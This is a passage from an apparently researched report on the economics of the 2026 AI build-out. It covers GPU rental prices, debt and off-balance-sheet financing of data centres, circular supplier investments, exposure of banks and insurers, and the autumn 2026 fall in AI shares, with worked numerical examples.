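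By late November, capacity was also easier to find. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. Brokers told the same publication that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers they no longer needed (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). SpaceX cut its rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what Anthropic and Google pay for large ones. Small customers had been paying extra because chips were scarce, and most of that premium has gone. Ornn's B200 price fell 9% from its November peak, and its B300 price fell 24% from its October peak.

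Two factors other than weak demand may explain much of this. Musk says that clusters of up to about 5,000 chips are getting cheaper while some large, tightly connected ones are getting more expensive, so SpaceX's average rental price is rising (EconoTimes, 2026, *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises*). New American restrictions on renting advanced chips to Chinese users also forced some customers out of the market. Ornn's head of markets told TechCrunch in December that the restrictions had caused a one-off dip. The head of one neocloud estimated that the restrictions might free about a gigawatt of computing capacity, which he thought was too little to create a serious glut.

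Chips waiting for power indicate a shortage of electricity, not of customers. Their absence from the market keeps rents high for now, but they will add to supply as soon as they are connected to the grid, much as ships on order do when they are delivered.

The following observations would help to settle the matter.

| What to watch | If demand exceeds supply | If supply exceeds demand |
|---|---|---|
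| Rents for large connected clusters | They hold or rise | They follow small clusters down |
| Leases that expire | Tenants renew at similar or higher rents | Tenants return chips, and owners cut rents to replace them |
| Stored chips that gain power | Rents barely move | Rents fall |
| Developers that raise prices to cover costs | Most customers stay | Use drops sharply |
| Paid work done by powered chips | It stays near capacity | It falls, even while contracts remain in force |

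In early December, only the top two rows had much evidence. The claim about large clusters came from a seller, and reports on lease renewals conflicted. The last row would be the most informative, but there is little public evidence on it. During the fibre boom, the equivalent traffic figures stayed secret until it was too late for them to be useful.

Large clusters were probably still scarce at the end of 2026, but this is little guide to whether they will be scarce in 2028. As in the shipping example, a shortage can last right up until a surplus begins. CFi notes a similar worry that chip makers may soon supply more chips than data centres can install.

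### Cheaper computation and the DeepSeek shock

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on many tests of reasoning. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $5.6 million, or 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 each. This estimate excluded the cost of buying the chips and of earlier research, but it was still far less than most people had assumed. Many investors concluded that AI companies would buy fewer chips if good models needed fewer, and on 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by almost $600 billion.

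Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied by citing the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found many new uses for the cheaper power.

Whether this happens depends on how strongly use responds to price. Suppose a new method lets each chip do k times as much work, and the price of that work falls to 1/k of its old level. If a 1% price cut raises use by e%, use grows by a factor of k^e, and the computation needed to supply it changes by a factor of k^(e−1). Meta expects to improve the cost efficiency of its Muse models more than tenfold in a year, so the table uses k = 10.

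| Increase in use for each 1% price cut | Total use | Computation needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.2 times as much | 0.3 times as much |
| 1% | 10 times as much | The same |
| 1.3% | 20 times as much | Twice as much |

Companies did not buy fewer chips after the DeepSeek shock. The four largest builders spent about 64% more in 2025 than in 2024, and increased their spending even faster in 2026. But this is weak support for Nadella, because spending on capacity reflects the demand builders expect, which may differ from what customers want. Telecoms companies, for example, kept laying cable for years based on a wrong forecast.

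Prices in 2026 are better evidence of demand. Developers charge for AI by the token, a unit of text that is usually a short word or part of one. Phillips (2026) found in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that tokens became cheaper during the year while chips became more expensive to rent. If customers had bought the same number of tokens as before, fewer chips would have been needed and rents should have fallen. Use must have grown enough to outweigh the gain in efficiency, unless delays in supplying new chips account for the whole rise in rents.

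It is less clear that lower prices caused the growth. Anthropic reported that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second quarter and the third, or about 5% of second-quarter revenue. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so higher use must have added about $6 billion, or roughly half of second-quarter revenue. A 5% price cut could hardly have raised use that much, so most of the growth must have come from better models and new customers, which would have raised demand for chips even at unchanged prices.

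The same price movements hurt developers that rent computing. They pay more for each chip-hour and charge less for each token, so they need continual gains in efficiency to maintain their margins. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15% in the third quarter, largely because of expensive short-term computing.

Growth in token use has recently slowed, according to some of the trackers that CFi cites. If it keeps slowing while efficiency improves, the advances that made AI affordable would begin to leave chips idle, as multiplexing did with optical fibre. Price cuts may also lose their effect on demand, as they have with solar panels, once computing is a small part of a business's spending on AI and most of the rest goes on staff who set up the system and check its work. Further growth would then depend on models that need less checking or can do work that nobody yet pays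 for AI to do.

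## How the AI build-out is financed and who would bear the losses

Until 2026 the hyperscalers paid for most of their data centres with cash from their other businesses. If customers had failed to appear, the losses would have fallen mainly on the hyperscalers' shareholders, as they fell on railway shareholders in the 1840s. Heavy borrowing has since exposed many others to losses, including bondholders, insurers, pension savers and banks.

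### From profits to borrowing

Free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations minus its capital spending. If operations bring in $100 billion and the company spends $60 billion on data centres, it has $40 billion left to save or pay to shareholders. If it doubles its spending to $120 billion, free cash flow becomes −$20 billion, and it must use savings, sell shares or borrow. It can still report a large profit that year, because its accounts spread the cost of the chips in those data centres over several years.

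Oracle's free cash flow had turned negative by 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the combined free cash flow of the five hyperscalers will be negative in 2026. According to a November Reuters story on the Bank of England's Financial Stability Report, the largest cloud companies were on track to sell more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. That is well over twice the 2025 total.

The US Federal Reserve (the Fed) uses a broader measure that covers all debt tied to advanced computing. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that such borrowing passed $680 billion by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. It made up about 31% of the investment-grade debt that companies outside finance issued in 2026, up from less than 6% three years earlier. The Fed puts the outstanding public debt at more than $1.1 trillion. Private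 loans would add to that, but nobody has a full count of them.

What a lender relies on for repayment depends on who borrows.

| Borrower | Typical lenders | What should repay the debt |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler | Bond funds, insurers, pension funds | Profits of the whole company |
| Data-centre developer or joint venture | Bond buyers, private credit funds, banks | Rent from a hyperscaler or an AI developer |
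| Neocloud | Private credit funds, high-yield bond buyers, banks | Customers' contracts and the resale value of the chips |

CoreWeave helped establish the neocloud loan. In May 2024 a group led by the investment firm Blackstone agreed to lend it $7.5 billion, with its chips and customer contracts as security. Such a loan is fairly safe while the customers pay. If they stop, the lender owns chips at a time when many other lenders may be trying to sell theirs.

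Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), told members of the European Parliament that large bond sales had raised hyperscalers' borrowing costs in both dollars and euros. But Lagarde (2026) reported only small, temporary effects on similar companies' bonds and no significant effect on government borrowing costs. So far, then, lenders are charging hyperscalers more because of how much they borrow, but have not pulled back from companies in general.

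### Hyperion: how a data centre stays off the balance sheet

A hyperscaler can also use a data centre without itself borrowing the money for it, as Meta arranged to do with Hyperion, a campus in Louisiana.

1. In October 2025 Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital formed a joint venture to own the campus. Funds that Blue Owl manages took 80% and Meta kept 20%.
2. A separate company, set up for the deal, sold about $27 billion of bonds that mature in 2049. The bonds had an A+ rating and yielded 6.58%. Meta is not the borrower.
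3. The joint venture uses the money to put up the buildings and install power and cooling equipment.
4. Meta has agreed to rent the campus from 2029. The first lease lasts only four years, after which Meta can renew or leave.
5. Four years' rent cannot repay a bond that lasts until 2049, so Meta has also given a residual value guarantee. If it leaves in the first 16 years and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta must pay the difference, up to about $28 billion.

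Under American accounting rules, a company records a lease as a liability only when it starts using the building, and it counts only the years it is reasonably certain to stay. It records a guarantee of this kind only when it will probably have to pay. Meta has recorded nothing for the Louisiana guarantee because it judges that it probably won't have to pay, according to company filings cited in *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

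Suppose the rent is about $2.5 billion a year, just enough to repay $27 billion over 20 years at 6.58% interest, and that the guaranteed value always equals the remaining debt.

| Date | Situation | Meta's recorded liability |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Builders are at work and Meta has signed the lease | None |
| 2029 | Meta moves in | About $8.4 billion, the discounted value of four years' rent |
| 2033 | Meta renews for four years | About $8.4 billion again |
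| 2033 | Meta leaves, with $24 billion of debt outstanding and a campus worth $10 billion | $14 billion |

Meta will never record even a third of the $27 billion at any one time if all goes well, but if demand for AI collapses, the liability will grow just as Meta's profits are falling. The ECB warns that after disappointing earnings the full debt "would gradually be recognised on balance sheets", which would also weaken the companies' credit ratings (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*).

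The bondholders in this example lose money only if Meta cannot pay or the shortfall exceeds the limit on its guarantee. Meta therefore bears most of the risk it would have borne as the owner, and pays more interest, through its rent, than it would on its own bonds. In return, it keeps most of the debt out of its accounts and gains some flexibility. If Meta no longer needs the campus in 2033 but other companies do, it can leave without paying anything.

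### Why one central bank counted $3 trillion and another $4 trillion

Hyperion is a small part of what large technology companies have committed to off their balance sheets. In November 2026 the Fed counted more than $3 trillion of these commitments at Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. The total includes leases that have not begun, residual value guarantees, and take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer must pay for an agreed amount even if it no longer wants it. A few days later, Puga (2026) gave the ECB's estimate of more than $4 trillion in *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability*.

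The ECB used different methods and added one company, Anthropic, whose inclusion could account for most of the difference. Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the Fed's total from the seven companies' filings and arrived at $3.18 trillion. Adding Anthropic's commitments of about $895 billion would raise that to almost $4.1 trillion, though the Anthropic figure is for a slightly later date.

| Commitments of the seven companies, mid-2026 | Amount | Largest single company |
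|---|---|---|
| Leases that have not begun | $1.14 trillion | Microsoft, $329 billion |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | Alphabet, $707 billion |
| Guarantees for other companies, at their maximum | $115 billion | Alphabet, $51 billion |

The same seven companies' recorded debt is much smaller. Fed governor Michael Barr expected it to pass $800 billion by the end of 2026 and said the unrecorded commitments had been growing faster, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026).

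The Fed warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, partly because the commitments are undiscounted, so it would be wrong to add them and call the result $4 trillion of debt. If the companies paid their $1.14 trillion of rent evenly over 15 years, the payments would be worth about $790 billion today at a 5% discount rate. The companies will also receive something for their money. If a hyperscaler has promised to buy $10 billion of chips that turn out to be worth only $4 billion to it, it has lost $6 billion rather than the full $10 billion.

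The totals can count the same computing twice, as the AI companies' combined revenue can. If Anthropic promises a cloud company $100 for computing, and the cloud company promises a chipmaker $60 for the chips, the total is $160, although part of Anthropic's $100 would pay for the chips. If Anthropic cannot pay, the cloud company still owes the chipmaker $60. The $4 trillion is therefore a poor estimate of possible losses, but it helps show how far one company's failure could spread.

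Guarantees make up only about 4% of Cape Fear Advisors' total, but they are growing quickly. On 17 August 2026, after the date of the figures in the table, Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion at an Ohio campus that the developer SB Energy is building and that OpenAI will rent. Nvidia must pay if the tenant becomes insolvent or misses payments and does not make them up. The guarantee takes effect as leases begin and shrinks over 20 years. This agreement nearly doubled the total in the table's last row, to $220 billion.

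### Circular financing in round numbers

Nvidia's guarantee helps a customer obtain a data centre. Other suppliers invest directly in their customers, which is how circular financing usually begins.

Suppose a chipmaker sells $20 billion of chips a year to companies that pay with their own money. It then finds a new customer:

1. The chipmaker buys $10 billion of new shares in an AI developer.
2. The developer spends the $10 billion on chips, which cost the chipmaker $3 billion to make.
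3. The chipmaker reports sales of $30 billion, an increase of 50%, and $7 billion of extra profit.
4. A year later, another investor buys shares in the developer at a price 50% higher. The chipmaker now values its stake at $15 billion and reports a further gain of $5 billion.

| | Without the deal | With the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker's reported sales | $20 billion | $30 billion |
| Cash the chipmaker receives from outside the loop | $20 billion | $20 billion |
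| Chipmaker's extra reported profit | – | $12 billion |
| Change in the chipmaker's cash | – | −$3 billion |
| What the developer's own customers pay for AI | $2 billion | $2 billion |

The real outside demand comes from the developer's customers, who are paying no more on the day of the deal than before. If the new chips help the developer win many more customers, the chipmaker has made a good investment. If the developer fails, the chipmaker writes off $15 billion, which cancels the $12 billion of extra profit and leaves a loss of $3 billion, the cost of making the chips.

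The chipmaker's shareholders could lose far more than $3 billion. If investors valued the company at ten times its yearly sales, the deal would add $100 billion to its market value, and all of that could disappear when sales returned to $20 billion.

A similar investment does much less to distort sales when the customer could have raised the money elsewhere. If other investors were willing to invest the $10 billion, the developer would have bought the same chips anyway. The distortion is also smaller when the investment is small relative to the customer's purchases. If a supplier invests $10 billion in a company that spends $100 billion on its products, it has paid for at most a tenth of those sales.

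### The main deals

The largest circular deals involve two AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and one neocloud, CoreWeave.

| Supplier | Customer | What the supplier provides | What the customer buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | OpenAI | A plan in September 2025 to invest up to $100 billion, followed by a $30 billion investment in early 2026 | Computing that runs on Nvidia chips |
| AMD, another chipmaker | OpenAI | The right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, if OpenAI and AMD's share price meet certain targets | Chips that draw up to six gigawatts |
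| Microsoft and Nvidia | Anthropic | Investments of up to $5 billion and $10 billion, announced in November 2025 | $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud computing, which runs on Nvidia chips |
| Nvidia | CoreWeave | An ownership stake, and a promise to buy unsold computing, initially worth $6.3 billion, until 2032 | Nvidia chips |

AMD's agreement differs from the example because AMD pays in its own shares. If the deal makes investors more optimistic about AMD, its shares rise, and OpenAI's right to buy them becomes more valuable. OpenAI could then sell some of the shares to help pay for AMD's chips. In effect, AMD's other shareholders give OpenAI a discount that grows with the share price.

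Amazon and Alphabet also own stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Both report gains when those stakes rise in value, as the chipmaker does in step 4. According to Lichtenberg, the ECB links "other income" at both companies to these revaluations. Accounting rules allow these gains, but an investor who wants to know what the two companies earn from customers should exclude them.

Anthropic's growth depends little on circular investment, in which suppliers fund their own customers. Microsoft and Nvidia together agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, less than its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Some of that revenue may come from companies spending their own investors' money, but circular investments explain only a small part of it. OpenAI is more exposed because investors cover about half of its spending, and several of the largest are also its suppliers.

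Chipmakers also support sales by guaranteeing lenders a minimum resale value for chips used as collateral. Suppose a neocloud borrows to buy a $40,000 chip, and the chipmaker promises the lender that the chip will sell for at least $15,000 after three years. If the chip then sells for $5,000, the chipmaker must pay the $10,000 difference. Used chips are likely to be cheap when too many new ones are for sale, so the chipmaker would face these claims just as its sales were falling. Lucent and Nortel had the same problem with their loans to telecoms carriers.

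### Following a loss from a neocloud to a bank

Suppose a neocloud buys $10 billion of chips with $2 billion from shareholders and an $8 billion loan from a private credit fund. Repaying the loan over five years at 10% takes $2.1 billion a year. An AI developer has agreed to rent the chips for $3.5 billion a year, and running costs are $0.8 billion, which leaves the neocloud $2.7 billion a year to cover the loan payments.

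After a year the developer runs out of money. The neocloud finds new tenants, but they pay only $1.8 billion a year. That leaves $1 billion after running costs, so the neocloud defaults with $6.7 billion still to repay. The chips have four years of useful life left, and at a 10% discount rate their future earnings are worth about $3.2 billion.

The private credit fund raised the money for the loan from insurers and pension funds, and also borrowed from a bank. By the time of the default, the fund owed the bank $2.7 billion.

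| Who is exposed | Amount at stake | Amount recovered | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neocloud's shareholders | $2.0 billion | None | $2.0 billion |
| Insurers and pension funds that invested in the credit fund | $4.0 billion | $0.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Bank that lent to the credit fund | $2.7 billion | $2.7 billion | None |

The bank loses nothing because others take the losses first. But it may now refuse to lend to similar funds, or demand early repayment where its contracts allow. Those funds would then have to sell loans or stop making new ones, including to companies outside AI.

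A real fund makes many loans, and most of them would still be repaid if one neocloud failed, unless the borrowers all depended on the same few AI developers.

**Hyperscalers and chipmakers.** Where a large company has signed the lease or given a guarantee, it bears the loss before the lenders do. The Fed notes that these leases and guarantees could pass losses to the largest technology companies in a downturn. Those companies are also the main reason for confidence in the system, because they have highly profitable businesses outside AI. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that the Fed compares the build-out with the telecoms boom of the 1990s and says strong cash flows limited the hyperscalers' need to borrow until 2026. The new telecoms companies had no such income.

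High-yield bond funds, private credit vehicles, business development companies (American funds that lend mostly to small and medium-sized firms) and life insurers hold much of the riskier debt. By the autumn of 2026, the funds' prices had fallen, investors were taking out more money than they put in, and managers were limiting withdrawals, according to Yicai's summary of the Fed's findings. These limits keep the funds from having to sell loans in a hurry, but they also keep investors from getting their money out. The ECB also warns that rising leverage and withdrawals could leave some European investment funds short of cash.

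**Insurers and pension funds.** Life insurers can wait for prices to recover, because most of their customers cannot demand their money at once. But they hold little capital relative to their assets. Suppose an insurer has $100 of assets and owes its policyholders $92. If it loses half of a $5 investment in risky AI debt, its capital falls by almost a third, from $8 to $5.50. The Fed found that leverage at the largest life insurers remained near its historical high. But the ECB judges that insurers and pension funds in Europe have coped with rising interest rates and volatile markets.

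**Banks.** The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology companies, data-centre developers, private credit vehicles and the utilities that supply them. Much of this is safe lending to profitable firms. The Fed calls the banking system "sound and resilient", and banks' capital is near record levels. In its 2025 stress test, the Fed modelled a recession in which 22 large banks lost about $550 billion, and all of them stayed above their minimum capital requirements. A 10% loss on the whole AI exposure would be about $100 billion, though in a real downturn it would come on top of losses on other loans.

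European banks have less at stake. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) concludes that a fall in AI-related assets would not hurt them much directly, but could hurt them indirectly through their close links with funds and other non-banks. It also finds that their capital, profits and cash reserves leave them well placed to absorb shocks.

The Bank of England is more worried about the connections between these groups than about any one of them. In November it called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters, and warned that this makes stress in one area more likely to spread. Barr similarly warned, in a speech that Lichtenberg quotes, that investors who cannot tell who holds the losses may sell everything that could be affected. In a survey of 23 of the Fed's market contacts in September and October, 87% named AI as an important risk to the financial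 system, up from 50% in the spring.

The ECB sees parallels with the subprime mortgage boom that ended in the crisis of 2008. In that boom, too, banks kept large debts off their balance sheets. In December 2007 Citigroup took back $49 billion of assets from its investment vehicles to prevent a forced sale.

But those vehicles held long-term assets and depended heavily on short-term borrowing, so they were in trouble as soon as lenders refused to renew it. Hyperion's bondholders cannot demand repayment before 2049. Losses on such debt would probably emerge over years, as leases end and guarantees fall due. Neoclouds and leveraged funds are more likely to fail quickly, because they must refinance sooner. The central banks' findings suggest that a bad outcome for AI would hurt shareholders and non-bank lenders first, and would threaten banks only if it coincided with a wider recession or a panic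 over who held the losses.

### What the boom has added to American output

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices.

The first figure is surprisingly low, since the four largest builders alone plan to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, over 2% of American GDP. But some of that spending is in other countries or has little to do with AI, and much of the rest buys imported equipment, which does not count towards American output. If a data centre costs $100 and $70 of that buys chips and other equipment from abroad, it adds at most $30 to GDP. It adds even less if the electricians who wire it would otherwise have been working on another building.

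Share prices affect output because people spend more when they feel richer. The 0.3% of output that Furman attributes to share prices is roughly $95 billion a year. If households spend an extra three cents a year for every dollar their shares gain, their shares would have to gain about $3.2 trillion to produce that much spending.

Furman finds that signs of higher productivity from AI are "debatable and not large". Most of the gain to the economy so far has therefore come from building data centres and from optimism about their future, both of which could reverse. If construction stopped and the gains in share prices vanished within a year, this would directly reduce growth by about 0.6 percentage points. That is about half the swing in technology investment that accompanied the mild recession of 2001. Foreign suppliers, such as chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea, would bear much of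 the fall in orders.

Furman's estimate does not cover a reduction in lending. If insurers and credit funds lost enough on AI to stop financing other businesses, output could fall by much more than the boom added to it. The size of the fall would depend on how much more the industry borrows first. The 0.6% figure will also be out of date if the hyperscalers spend as much in 2027 as they now plan.

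## The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

AI companies can borrow and sell shares on the scale they need only while investors are confident, and that confidence weakened in the second half of 2026. Chinese AI shares began to fall in July and American ones in October. The Nasdaq Composite closed 18% below its record on 20 November, then recovered part of the loss.

The American run-up had lasted almost four years. The Nasdaq Composite rose from about 10,500 at the end of 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 27,600 on 6 October 2026. Shares in companies that supply AI hardware rose much further. Nvidia's rose from about $18 in January 2023 to $147 in November 2024, according to *Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026). Shares in Broadcom, another chipmaker, rose from about $47 to $325 in three years. At its peak in October 2026, Nvidia was worth about $5.7 trillion.

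### Warnings that came early

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August 2025 that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI. In October, the Bank of England warned that the risk of a sharp fall was growing. Michael Burry criticized depreciation practices in November, and Robin Greenwood judged AI to be in an "early bubble" in January 2026.

| Warning | Nasdaq at the time | Rise to the October 2026 record | Change to 20 November 2026 | Change to 4 December 2026 |
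|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, August 2025 | about 21,600 | +28% | +5% | +12% |
| Bank of England, October 2025 | about 23,000 | +20% | −2% | +5% |
| Burry, November 2025 | about 23,500 | +17% | −4% | +3% |
| Greenwood, January 2026 | about 23,200 | +19% | −3% | +4% |

Someone who sold after one of these warnings missed a gain of 17 to 28%. By 20 November 2026 three of the four sellers were slightly ahead, but two weeks later all four were behind again, before counting interest on their cash. Being early cost much less than in 1998, when a short seller of internet shares had to withstand a fivefold rise. But none of the four warnings gave a date, so they were of little help in deciding when to sell.

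### China's shares fell first

The STAR 50 index tracks leading technology companies listed in Shanghai, many of them chipmakers. It rose about 75% between April and June 2026 and peaked on 30 June, according to *China's Equity Market Plunges 40% As Chipmakers Lose Half Their Value* (2026). It then lost 40%, or about $480 billion, in less than four months, according to The Straits Times' *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026). A 40% fall is just enough to count as a crash, but the index was still about 5% above its level before the spring rally (1.75 × 0.6 = 1.05).

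At their most expensive, the index's shares cost nearly 250 times the past year's earnings and more than 80 times the earnings expected over the next year. Buyers were counting on profits to roughly triple. By late October the shares cost about 100 times past earnings, compared with 30 for the Nasdaq-100, which covers the Nasdaq's largest companies outside finance. A 40% fall in price alone would have reduced the ratio only to about 150, so unless the index's membership changed, profits must have risen by about half while the shares were falling.

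No single event set off the selling. Traders blamed high prices, tax bills and the threat of an American ban on Chinese equipment in data centres. Shares in Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, two optical-parts makers that such a ban would hurt, fell by about 60%. Small investors had applied for 8,000 times as many shares in the robot maker Unitree as were available to them, and the price halved within three months of the August listing. The fund manager Wang Zhuo expects China's chipmakers to end up in a price war "just like all other Chinese manufacturers", which is what happened to the solar companies.

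The index has since recovered some of its losses. It rose more than 11% on 27 November, then fell more than 3% on the morning of 1 December, according to 第一财经's *科创50指数跌超3%* (2026).

### From the October record to 4 December

American shares held up better at first. In late October, when the STAR 50 was down 40%, the Nasdaq Composite was only 6% below its record.

| Date (2026) | Nasdaq Composite | Below its record |
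|---|---|---|
| 6 October | 27,600 | – |
| Late October | about 25,900 | 6% |
| 5 November | 24,315 | 11.9% |
| 13 November | about 25,100 | 9% |
| 19 November | 23,879 | 13.5% |
| 20 November | 22,618 | 18.1% |
| 3 December | 24,773 | 10.2% |
| 4 December | 24,187 | 12.4% |

The exact record, 27,599.79, comes from *Nasdaq 100 Briefly Slips Into a Bear Market* (Faisal, 2026). It is consistent with *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026), which puts the 5 November close of 24,315 at 11.9% below the record. The levels for 19 November and 3 December are calculated from the next day's close and change in points. The levels for late October and 13 November are less precise because they come from rounded percentages.

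The Nasdaq lost 5.5% on 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, and had regained about a quarter of its total loss by the end of the following week. The heaviest selling came in the week of 16 to 20 November. The Nasdaq-100 lost 10.4%, its worst week since March 2020. Several reports say this of the Nasdaq as a whole, but the broader Composite lost about 10%, slightly less than in one week of April 2025, when President Trump's tariffs alarmed investors. The Composite fell 5.3% on Friday 20 November alone, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell for the seventh day in a row.

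The Nasdaq then gained 9.5% by 3 December. The next day it lost 2.4% after news that OpenAI's revenue was short of its target. After that fall, the index had recovered a little under a third of its losses and would have to rise 14% to regain its record.

### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, in the middle of the worst week. It raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, the largest such sale on record. The price touched $115.10 soon after trading began and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, according to IANS's *Nasdaq posts worst week since Covid-19 pandemic over AI-linked fears* (2026). On 20 November it fell to $88.30, according to Troise and Veiga's *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* (2026), though some other reports give $88.91.

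A large share sale can lower the price of other companies' shares even if nobody thinks those companies are worth less, because investors may sell their existing shares to buy the new ones. Suppose investors hold $1,000 billion of AI shares, and a new AI company sells them another $80 billion. If they put no new money into AI shares, the old shares must fall to $920 billion, a drop of 8%. If they raise half of the $80 billion by selling shares outside AI, the old AI shares fall by only 4%.

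In practice, bargain hunters may buy the old shares when they become cheaper, so the effect depends on how many do so and how quickly. Standard theory predicts a tiny effect, but Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen estimated in 2021 that each dollar moving into or out of the stock market changes its total value by about $5. On that estimate, Anthropic's sale would have reduced the value of other shares by roughly $400 billion. Nasdaq companies lost more than $4 trillion that week, according to *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026), so the sale could explain about a tenth of the loss.

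Investors could also have sold other shares in advance to raise cash. This is consistent with the S&P 500's run of losses, which began a week before the sale, on 12 November. But Jensen Huang left as Nvidia's chief executive that day, which could also explain the timing.

Anthropic's shares soon recovered. On 4 December, as most AI shares fell, they rose more than 4% to a new high, their seventh daily gain in a row, according to 每日经济新闻's *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售！* (2026). That high must have been above $97.17. Bad news for OpenAI may have helped Anthropic, its main rival. Some investors were probably also buying ahead of 21 December, when Anthropic is due to join the Nasdaq-100 and funds that track the index will have to buy its shares.

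Early prices are a poor guide to later ones, though. Shares in SpaceX, which held the previous record for the largest first share sale, rose nearly 50% in three days but were below their offer price a month later. Anthropic's market value passed $2 trillion at its first-day peak, so the company can have sold only 5 or 6% of its shares. The owners of the rest could greatly increase the supply by selling, as insiders at internet companies did when their lock-ups expired. OpenAI may also sell shares to the public.

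### What fell and what held up

Companies that sell equipment for new data centres, or borrow heavily to build them, fell much further than the hyperscalers.

| | 5 November | 20 November | 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave (neocloud) | −9.8% | −12% | −12% |
| AMD (chipmaker) | −17.3% | −13.3% | about −8% |
| Nvidia (chipmaker) | −9.3% | −13.8% | −7.8% |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft | −2% to −4% | – | from slightly down to just over −3% |
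| S&P 500 | −4.4% | −3.7% | −1.5% |

CoreWeave's shares fell to $39.46 on 20 November, below their March 2025 IPO price of $40 (KSL, *Nasdaq wipes out gains for the year*). Oracle, which has borrowed more relative to its size than the other hyperscalers, reached its lowest share price in more than three years on 4 December. Nvidia's shares fell 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*).

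Companies with little connection to AI often gained. On 20 November the food company General Mills rose 3.7% and the homebuilder Lennar 1%. An hour before the close on 4 December, the S&P 500 was down 1.5%, but more of its companies were rising than falling, according to the Associated Press article *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

Chipmakers' shares fell further than hyperscalers' shares. This is consistent with investors expecting less construction, because a hyperscaler can stop building and still earn money from its existing customers. It is not conclusive, because chipmakers' shares had also risen more and usually swing more than the market in both directions.

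### Testing the explanations

Commentators attributed the fall mainly to doubts about the returns on AI spending, higher interest rates, the midterm elections and the turmoil at Nvidia.

Higher interest rates cannot explain the three worst days, because bond yields fell on each of them as investors sold shares and bought government bonds. The yield on ten-year US government bonds fell from 4.90% to 4.84% on 5 November, from 5.04% to 4.93% on 20 November, and from 5.08% to 5.02% on 4 December. But it rose by 0.2 percentage points between the first two of those days. In the formula P = D/(r − g), with growth of 5%, raising the required return from 8% to 8.2% lowers a share's value by about 6%, so high rates may have made AI shares more fragile. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) put the chance of another rate rise in December at about 95%.

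The midterm elections probably hastened the fall, but they did not start it, as the Nasdaq had been falling since early October. Candidates who wanted to slow data-centre construction won federal and state races, and voters backed local bans. Fewer new data centres would mean fewer orders for chips and power equipment, and GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, fell 7.5% on 5 November. But the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, rose 3% the day after the vote. CoreWeave, which already runs many data centres, fell almost 10%, even though limits on construction should, if anything, make existing centres more valuable. Investors may have worried more about its plans to expand.

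News of a personal scandal involving Nvidia's Jensen Huang broke on 8 November, and he left four days later. On 20 November Reuters reported that regulators were examining the company's accounting. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November, and American share futures rose sharply that day. Senators questioned him on 3 December about Nvidia chips that had ended up in China. The next day Nvidia confirmed that its quarterly report would be late and disclosed a serious weakness in its financial controls.

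Nvidia cannot have caused most of the fall, however. The Nasdaq was already 11.9% below its record on 5 November, before the scandal. Nvidia had lost about 23% by then, almost half of what it would lose by 20 November. In the worst week its market value fell from roughly $3.9 trillion to $3 trillion, a drop equal to only about a fifth of the total loss on the Nasdaq. Nvidia's troubles could have hurt other companies too, since it invests in its customers and guarantees some of their obligations, but AMD's fall on 5 November had nothing to do with Huang.

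The remaining explanation, doubts about returns, best accounts for why AI shares fell while others held up. On 4 December the bad news was about AI revenue. In Tokyo, shares in SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss within the day. Yet there had been no general collapse in AI companies' results. Nvidia's quarterly revenue had just doubled, and the ECB found that hyperscalers' earnings had broadly kept pace with expectations, but the amount they needed to borrow had grown. Croucher describes the fall as investors' judgement of how AI is financed rather than of the technology, and the heavy losses at CoreWeave and Oracle support that view.

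The other explanations may still account for the timing. As in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, an election or a scandal may have set off selling by investors who already thought prices were too high. But the same falls could have occurred without a bubble if investors had become less sure of future profits.

### How statistical bubble tests work

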